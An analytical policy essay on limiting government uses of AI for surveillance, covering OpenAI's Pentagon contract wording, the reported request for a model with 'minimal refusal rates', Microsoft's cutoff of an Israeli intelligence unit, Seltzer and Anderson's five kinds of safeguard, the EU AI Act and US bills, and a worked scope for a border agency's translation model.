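The most important word is "intentionally." American agencies have long said that when they collect messages between foreign targets and Americans, they collect the Americans' side only incidentally. The digital rights group EFF objects that this reasoning treats a great deal of surveillance as unintentional. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were Americans, the military had location data on nearly a million Americans without having set out to track any of them.

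In American surveillance law, "U.S. persons" usually means citizens and permanent residents, along with American companies and some associations. "Nationals" adds a few people, such as those born in American Samoa. Neither term covers a student on a visa, a tourist or somebody in the country unlawfully. OpenAI has published no other definition, so the contract seems to leave out the people the government has been looking for in tax and health records.

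The wording on commercially acquired data closes part of a gap because it includes "use" as well as purchase. Otherwise, agencies could have argued that the limit did not apply to data they already owned. Laperruque points to a remaining doubt, because the government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching for an American in a database it already holds. The contract also covers "tracking" and "monitoring", but the published parts do not define these terms.

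Four invented requests show how the wording might work in practice.

| Request to the model | Does the amended wording forbid it? |
|---|---|
| List the Americans who went to Friday's protest, using bought phone data | Almost certainly, since it deliberately tracks U.S. persons |
| Map every phone that visited a foreign consulate | Unclear, since the agency can call any Americans on the map incidental |
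| Summarise what our files contain on these 200 Americans | Unclear, since the agency may deny that reading its own files is surveillance |
| Do the same for 200 foreign students in Boston | Probably not, since they are not U.S. persons |

OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. That would be a valuable protection, which people who answered the 1940 census did not have. But the published extracts give a version date only for the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. They cite the surveillance laws by name only, which a government lawyer could read to include later amendments.

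OpenAI trusts its technical controls more than the contract's wording. It runs the model on its own cloud service instead of handing over a copy. It can operate software that detects forbidden uses, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the military. These arrangements give it a chance to notice misuse, which Anthropic lacked. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, thinks such controls may be the most meaningful protection available, because contract disputes are usually settled long after the harm. She also asks which contract term would take precedence if OpenAI's software blocked a lawful request. OpenAI has not published an answer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

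### Did OpenAI agree to "minimal refusal rates"?

In September 2026, The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. One document contained a request to OpenAI for a version of its model with "minimal refusal rates". Such a model would be useful to soldiers, since ordinary models sometimes refuse harmless questions about explosives or wounds. But it would also remove one of the few safeguards that could stop an improper request without anyone having to report it.

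OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the company accepted those words. OpenAI's spokesman said the document was an early draft and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase at the company's request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number as the disputed document, P00003. A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

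The documents prove that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, but not that OpenAI agreed. Two drafts can carry the same version number, and an office that handles hundreds of pages can send out the wrong one. The lawyer's first answer is evidence against such a mix-up, but that answer may have been a mistake too. The government could settle the question by releasing the signed page.

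The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract of 27 February, so the public cannot check the controls on which OpenAI says its limits depend. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but this is weak evidence about those companies because the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks.

### The companies that accepted

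According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon announced on 1 May 2026 that eight companies would supply AI to its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A July letter from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about limits in these contracts. Some of the contracts may contain limits like OpenAI's, but without the texts, outsiders cannot tell whether a company negotiated protections or asked for none.

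Anthropic's refusal therefore excluded only its own model from the two uses, if it had ever been used for them, and did not prevent the use of other AI. Altman had predicted to his staff that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want".

A similar rule may reach civilian agencies, including those that hold tax returns, Medicaid records and immigration files. By March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, had proposed a contract term for civilian purchases. According to Tillipman, it would require suppliers to allow any lawful government purpose and forbid their AI systems to refuse an analysis because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. Under such a term, if an official asked a model to sort these agencies' records for a new purpose, the supplier could refuse only on legal grounds,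 and a model cannot reliably tell whether a court order applies to a particular file.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli customer, by contrast, the company acted only after the customer had used its service for years. In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The unit had begun storing the recordings there in 2022, and much of the material was in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

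Microsoft's terms of service prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, after reviewing its work for the Israeli military, the company said it had found no evidence of a breach. It did not look at customers' stored data, which it had promised to keep private, so a unit storing phone calls looked much like any other large customer. Months after the review, journalists reported on the unit, drawing on leaked internal documents and people who knew what the files contained. Microsoft then hired outside lawyers, who checked its own business records and found evidence that supported parts of the story, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

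On 25 September 2025 Microsoft cut the unit off from certain storage and AI services it had relied on. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the Guardian's reporters had drawn on information the company could not see. The withdrawal showed that a supplier can enforce its terms against an intelligence agency, at least a foreign one. But the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including its cybersecurity work.

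## Setting limits on AI deployments: what the record supports

Microsoft relied on its terms of service, but the people who build and run a data system have other ways to restrict it. Seltzer and Anderson describe five kinds of safeguard: substantive, methodological and technological, organisational, legal, and ethical. They consider few of them absolute. Safeguards mainly make misuse more expensive or politically riskier, and a government that goes ahead anyway may work more slowly and harm fewer people. Seltzer and Anderson were writing about censuses and registers, but each kind of safeguard has a counterpart for AI.

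### Five safeguards, from registers to models

A substantive safeguard means not collecting or keeping data that would single out a vulnerable group. The Dutch authorities adopted one soon after the war, when they removed religion from the census and the population register. The equivalent for an AI deployment is never connecting the model to certain data.

Seltzer and Anderson note that designers cannot always predict which trait a persecutor will choose. Victims have sometimes been city dwellers, people with higher education, or everyone who could read. Leaving a trait out also deprives programmes against discrimination of figures they need, which is why advocates for some minorities in the United States and Britain have been among the strongest supporters of detailed questions. A general-purpose model can infer a missing trait from ordinary text, such as a letter about a child's first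 communion, so the safeguard has to cover whole documents as well as fields.

Methodological and technological safeguards leave the data in place but make it less useful for finding people. Statisticians survey a sample instead of everyone, swap answers between records, or group the highest incomes together so that no rich person stands out. With AI, an operator can restrict the model's tools, for instance by letting it read one file at a time but not search the archive. The supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests. Such limits can work well. Nguyen and colleagues almost eliminated their software's ability to find people by both leaving them out of its index and training it to confuse images of the same person. But whoever runs the system can usually restore an index or a search tool, and the Pentagon has asked for a model that rarely refuses.

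Organisational safeguards divide control. The Dutch deliberately keep their population register decentralised. In one survey, the designers kept the linking file abroad, so nobody could match answers to names without help from someone outside the country. For AI, a separate body can hold the decryption key or approve each new use.

China's new system for tracing the people behind AI agents splits identifying information between two state bodies. The police ministry knows who a person is but not which agents are theirs, while the State Information Center knows which pseudonym an agent belongs to but not who is behind it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* concedes that a state can compel both to cooperate and that no cryptographic barrier would stop it, but argues that the order would at least leave a record in both agencies. That helps only if somebody outside the government can read the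 records. Requiring a second body's cooperation protects people only if that body is willing to refuse. Germany's Luca app had a similar weakness, because the health office that could unlock its data cooperated with the police.

Legal safeguards have the most varied record. The German toll act forbids using toll data for any other purpose, even under another law, and it withstood demands from ministers and police for two decades. The protections in American census law lasted less than four months after Pearl Harbor. A statute on AI could copy the German wording and name the uses that no other legal power can authorise.

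Seltzer and Anderson describe professional duty as an ethical safeguard that reminds people of their norms in daily work and gives them something to unite around when the law fails. Statisticians have had an international declaration of ethics since 1986 and a set of United Nations principles since 1994. Roger Jowell, who chaired the committee that drafted the 1986 declaration, thought its main value was educational. A code can still matter at a critical moment, as when a census employee in Colorado Springs objected to an FBI warrant.

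AI weakens this safeguard by reducing the number of people who have a chance to object. Twenty municipal officials worked on the first overview of Amsterdam's Jews and 25 typists helped copy the card index, but one analyst with a model could do the same work alone.

### Contracts, expiry dates, logs and shutdown plans

Some newer limits, such as contract terms, do not fit neatly into the five kinds. Contracts can set rules quickly, but Tillipman points out that they bind only the parties who sign them. Under an ordinary American federal contract, a supplier who thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and seek money later. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", a more flexible type of agreement in which the parties have only the remedies they negotiated. If another company builds a developer's model into its own product, the developer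 may have no direct say over that use.

An expiry date forces a decision, but its effect depends on what expires. An agency must stop using a model or ask again when its permission expires, but it gains freedom when a restriction expires. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suggest that Congress consider a sunset of one to two years for detailed rules on autonomous weapons, so that it can correct rules that prove too rigid. That is reasonable for technical standards, but it would be risky for a ban on domestic surveillance, because the ban would lapse if Congress deadlocked.

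Logs need an independent reader, and they have to cover every way of using the model, unlike the FBI's counts of its searches.

A shutdown plan sets out who switches a system off, what they destroy and how staff work without it. Singapore closed a system in an orderly way, but it did so in peacetime and had years to prepare. By contrast, ICE could not promise that it had found every copy of a Medicaid file it was supposed to delete, and the Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude. An agency could find such problems in advance by switching the model off for a day each year and having an outsider search for leftover copies. The plan should also cover portable devices, as the Afghan scanners show.

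### Three questions for any limit

Each limit can be judged by who can change it, whether outsiders would notice a change, and whether it would survive an emergency or a new government. The answers below are judgements based on the cases in earlier sections, and those cases over-represent failure.

| Limit | Who can change it | Would outsiders notice? | Emergency or new government |
|---|---|---|---|
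| Data never connected | Whoever controls the data | Often, if the change needs a new link or law | Fairly strong; strongest if nobody collected the data |
| Restricted tools and refusals | The operator or supplier | Rarely | Weak |
| Key or approval held elsewhere | Both bodies together | Perhaps, through the other body | Depends on that body's independence |
| Statute | The legislature | Usually, unless officials reinterpret it in secret | Mixed |
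| Professional duty | Each employee, or an employer who replaces them | Only if someone speaks out | Weak, though it may outlast the law |
| Contract | The parties | Only if they publish it | Weak |
| Expiry of a permission | The legislature or agency that renews it | Yes, if renewal is public | Mixed; renewal can become routine |
| Independent logs | Whoever appoints and funds the auditor | Yes, while the auditor is independent | Weak |
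| Tested shutdown plan | The operator | Only if it publishes the tests | Useful if staff act in time |

No single limit does well on all three questions, so an agency needs several. The extra limits add much less protection if one person can remove them all. Suppose that each of three limits has a 20% chance of failing in a crisis. The chance that all three fail is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if they fail independently, but 20% if one minister can lift them all with a single order. An agency with a statute, an outside key-holder and a short retention period is therefore much better protected than one with three carefully written internal policies.

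### What a model does not have in common with a register

When Singapore deleted its contact-tracing data, police lost a source they could not easily rebuild. Deleting a model achieves much less, because an agency can install another one, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic. Similarly, an invader who captured a general-purpose model without the agency's files would gain little beyond what anyone can download. The historical lessons about data therefore apply to AI almost unchanged, but the lessons about destroying or seizing a system apply mainly to the agency's files rather than the model.

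A register has no data on a question until someone collects the answers, but it is harder to know what information a model lacks. Even models without internet access could name some of the people in Wen and Li's anonymised interviews. According to Nguyen and colleagues, methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something mostly remove the influence of particular training examples and would need considerable adaptation to remove an ability. They also argue that an agency cannot avoid data protection law by choosing a model trained without images of people, because the law applies as soon as the agency runs the model on footage of people.

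Models also create records. If an official has a model write a one-line summary of each of 10,000 letters, the summaries form a new file that is easier to search than the letters. A rule that requires the letters to be deleted after a month may not apply to the summaries, so limits on AI need to cover what happens to its answers.

### Purpose limitation for trained models

Europe's purpose limitation rule covers only personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that the rule's protection can disappear once the data are anonymized or turned into a trained model.

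In one example, psychiatric patients at a university hospital volunteer recordings of their voices. Researchers anonymise the recordings and train a model that predicts depression or anxiety from speech. The hospital could sell the model to an insurer, because the model contains no personal data. The insurer could then run it on people who phone to apply for cover. European law would apply to those calls, but applicants who refuse consent might not get insurance. The patients' data rights would not protect these applicants, because they were never patients.

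Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose allowing developers to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone training a new model on an old dataset would have to find out why it was collected and show the new model fits that purpose. Developers would also have to assess which harmful secondary uses their model makes possible, including unintended ones, and register risky models in a public database. A supervisory authority could require "hosted access", in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and gives access only to suitable users.

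The rule suits the hospital's model, whose data had one clear purpose. It is hard to apply to a general-purpose model trained on millions of web pages, which people wrote for many different reasons. Depending on how strictly the rule is read, it would forbid almost every use of such a model or almost none. Attaching the purpose to each deployment, meaning the model together with the data and tools an agency gives it, makes more sense. Hosted access transfers better to general-purpose models, because a host can see how customers use a model and cut them off. But when an agency runs an open-weight model on its own machines, there is no host to do this.

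### "Intended purpose" and the security exclusion in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to regulating deployments. Many of its duties depend on a system's "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If that purpose falls in a listed high-risk area, such as parts of policing or border control, the provider must manage the risks, enable logging and allow for human oversight. A customer that changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This is a good rule against drift because it makes whoever changes the use responsible for it.

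Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, who wrote before the final text was public, object that a provider can avoid the stricter rules by describing a harmless purpose. They would let a public authority decide whether those rules apply, based on what people could do with the system. They also point out that the act regulates high-risk uses but does not treat the sale or transfer of a model as a risk in itself.

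A larger gap concerns the agencies with the most power, because Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them. An intelligence service can therefore give a model a new task without any duty under the act, as long as the task counts as national security. If an agency also uses the system for ordinary policing, the act applies to that use. Providers must register high-risk systems for policing and border control, but the entries go into a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

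India's data protection law draws a similar line. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company must obtain fresh consent or anonymise old customer data before training AI on it if the original consent did not cover training. The state needs no consent when it performs a legal function in the interest of security.

### American rules and bills in late 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin told Pentagon officials at a hearing that Congress had given them "really no law" on AI, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it had no interest in it. This assurance is weaker than it seems, because the government also maintains that it may buy Americans' location data without a warrant.

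In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required a Pentagon team to create a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models, as Basumallik and colleagues describe. The process could provide something like a written mandate for each deployment. But the team has until June 2027 to finish its framework, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so a watch-list tool for forty analysts could go unassessed.

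Presidential rules have been less durable. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that rescinded and replaced one President Biden issued 19 months earlier (Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026)). Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that the new memorandum directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. A supplier that repeatedly insists on its own limits on how its AI is used might fit that description.

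The Senate Armed Services Committee approved stricter rules that month in its draft of the 2027 defence act. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that people supervising autonomous weapons would need to be able to stop them, and that the systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would write the department's existing directive on autonomous weapons into law, so a defence secretary could no longer loosen it alone. However, the office that would test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds, which could leave it with too few staff to make a testing requirement effective.

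The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival bills. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The AI Guardrails Act would restrict domestic monitoring that lacks a legal basis for each individual but would allow temporary waivers, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026).

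Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its version of the defence act by mid-October. Liang describes the House committee's draft as leaving more to the Pentagon than the Senate's version does. The two chambers have to agree on one text, so the Senate's limits may not survive.

### A border agency adopts a translation model

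Suppose a border agency buys a general-purpose model to translate documents that asylum applicants bring. The model could also summarise, compare and search those documents, so the agency needs to write down which uses are allowed.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, listing its intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. This is a starting point for an agency's own statement of scope, but a model card only describes the developer's intentions. The agency's scope must also bind the agency, so it needs an end date and a procedure for changes as well.

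| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Translate applicants' documents so that caseworkers can read them |
| Data | Only the document that a caseworker uploads; no connection to the case archive, police files or the internet; the system deletes documents and translations after 30 days |
| People covered | Applicants with an open case, and anyone their documents mention |
| Permitted actions | Translate, and mark passages it cannot read; no summaries, scores, searches or comparisons |
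| Users | Sixty trained caseworkers with personal logins; the data protection authority receives a log of every instruction |
| Duration | Two years, then it stops unless parliament renews it after a published review |
| Change procedure | The agency publishes its proposal and reasons 60 days ahead; the authority can refuse; urgent changes lapse after 14 days |

Caseworkers save the translations they need in the applicant's case file, which has its own rules.

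In the first winter, nurses at a reception centre ask to use the model for prescriptions and doctors' letters. Nurses are not authorised users, so the scope does not allow this. But the change is easy to defend, since the task remains translation and the patient benefits. The authority might approve it on condition that patients agree and caseworkers never see the letters. A patient who needs insulin cannot wait 60 days, so the agency should use the urgent procedure or phone an interpreter.

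The delay illustrates an objection by Kornweitz. Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou proposed designing police AI to pause when a task may not fit its purpose and wait for a person to clear the task. Kornweitz replies that stopping a system can also harm people, for instance if they need it to get their documents. A scope should therefore specify how the work continues while the system is paused.

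A year later, a manager wants to add one sentence to the model's instructions, telling it to note anything that contradicts the applicant's interview. This would turn a translation tool into one that assesses honesty, though it looks like a smaller change than the nurses' request because the same caseworkers would use the tool on the same documents, with only the interview notes added. Under the AI Act, translating initial documents can count as preparatory work outside the high-risk rules, while helping to assess the reliability of evidence in an asylum claim is high-risk.

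Translation errors would also lead to false accusations. If each document has a 1% chance of an error that looks like a contradiction, an honest applicant with ten documents has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of being falsely flagged, so about 96 of every 1,000 such applicants would come under suspicion. Because the scope forbids comparisons, the manager would have to propose the change publicly, and the authority could ask for figures like these before deciding.

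Then, after a bomb attack, a new interior minister demands a list of everyone whose documents mention the bomber's home town. The minister suspends the change procedure by decree, so the written scope no longer protects anyone. The deletion rule still helps, because at 400 documents a day the system holds 12,000 documents at any time, rather than the 292,000 it would hold after two years without deletion.

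But the agency must keep the originals in its case archive to decide claims and appeals, and the minister can have another model read them. At the price calculated earlier for reading personal files, 292,000 documents would cost less than $4,500. Limiting the translation model does not protect the archive. The archive needs its own statute, preferably one that overrides other powers, as the German toll act does. Such a law could still let a judge release a named suspect's file, so police could investigate the attack without searching the papers of everyone from one town.

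### Who should decide, and at what cost

The Pentagon's main objection to suppliers' limits is that elected governments should set the rules. Tillipman criticises the "any lawful use" approach, but she agrees that companies should not settle questions of surveillance and targeting in private negotiations, and wants Congress and the courts to decide them. The record supports her, because the German toll act and the census statute have held up better than most promises by officials or companies.

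The objection is weaker when "the government" means an agency that interprets the law in secret. The census director, not the voters, sought to open the 1940 answers. Nor does a supplier overrule parliament by declining to sell a model for some use, since the agency can buy from a competitor. But suppliers gain too much power if they can disable a system during an operation. The two sides can avoid this by agreeing on limits before deployment, publishing them, and requiring notice before either side changes how the model behaves.

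Limits can also hinder security work and public services. Because German police could not use toll records, they took longer to catch the lorry driver who was shooting at other vehicles. Some FBI officials fear that stricter search rules make staff miss threats, and Seltzer and Anderson accept that most safeguards make data less useful. An agency that wants a wider scope can reasonably be asked to show what it would gain. The bulk telephone programme failed that test, but the agencies could point to substantial results from collecting foreigners' messages under Section 702. The test works less well for rare disasters, where a tool may prove useful only once. A short trial with a fixed end date is a fair compromise in those cases.

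The Pentagon's AI strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, says that "speed wins". The argument is that if China or Russia ignores limits on AI, an army that waits for approvals may lose. This is a serious concern where minutes matter, as in missile defence or stopping a cyber attack, but it is a much weaker argument when applied to records on a country's own residents. No foreign army gains an advantage because a border agency lacks a list of asylum seekers by religion, and an invader could use such a list if it existed. Congress has also taken a more balanced view than the slogan suggests. In the 2026 defence act, it directs the Pentagon to weigh the cost of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks when setting security rules for AI contractors.

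Many limits, such as logging an instruction or deleting a file after 30 days, take almost no time and do not delay a soldier. Outside approval does cause delay, so a scope can let staff act first when lives are in immediate danger and seek approval afterwards, as the EU's 2013 rules allowed for police searches of asylum fingerprints. Such exceptions tend to become routine, as France's yearly renewal of its data retention order shows. Publishing how often an agency uses the exception, and ending it automatically above a set number of uses, would make it harder for the exception to become routine.
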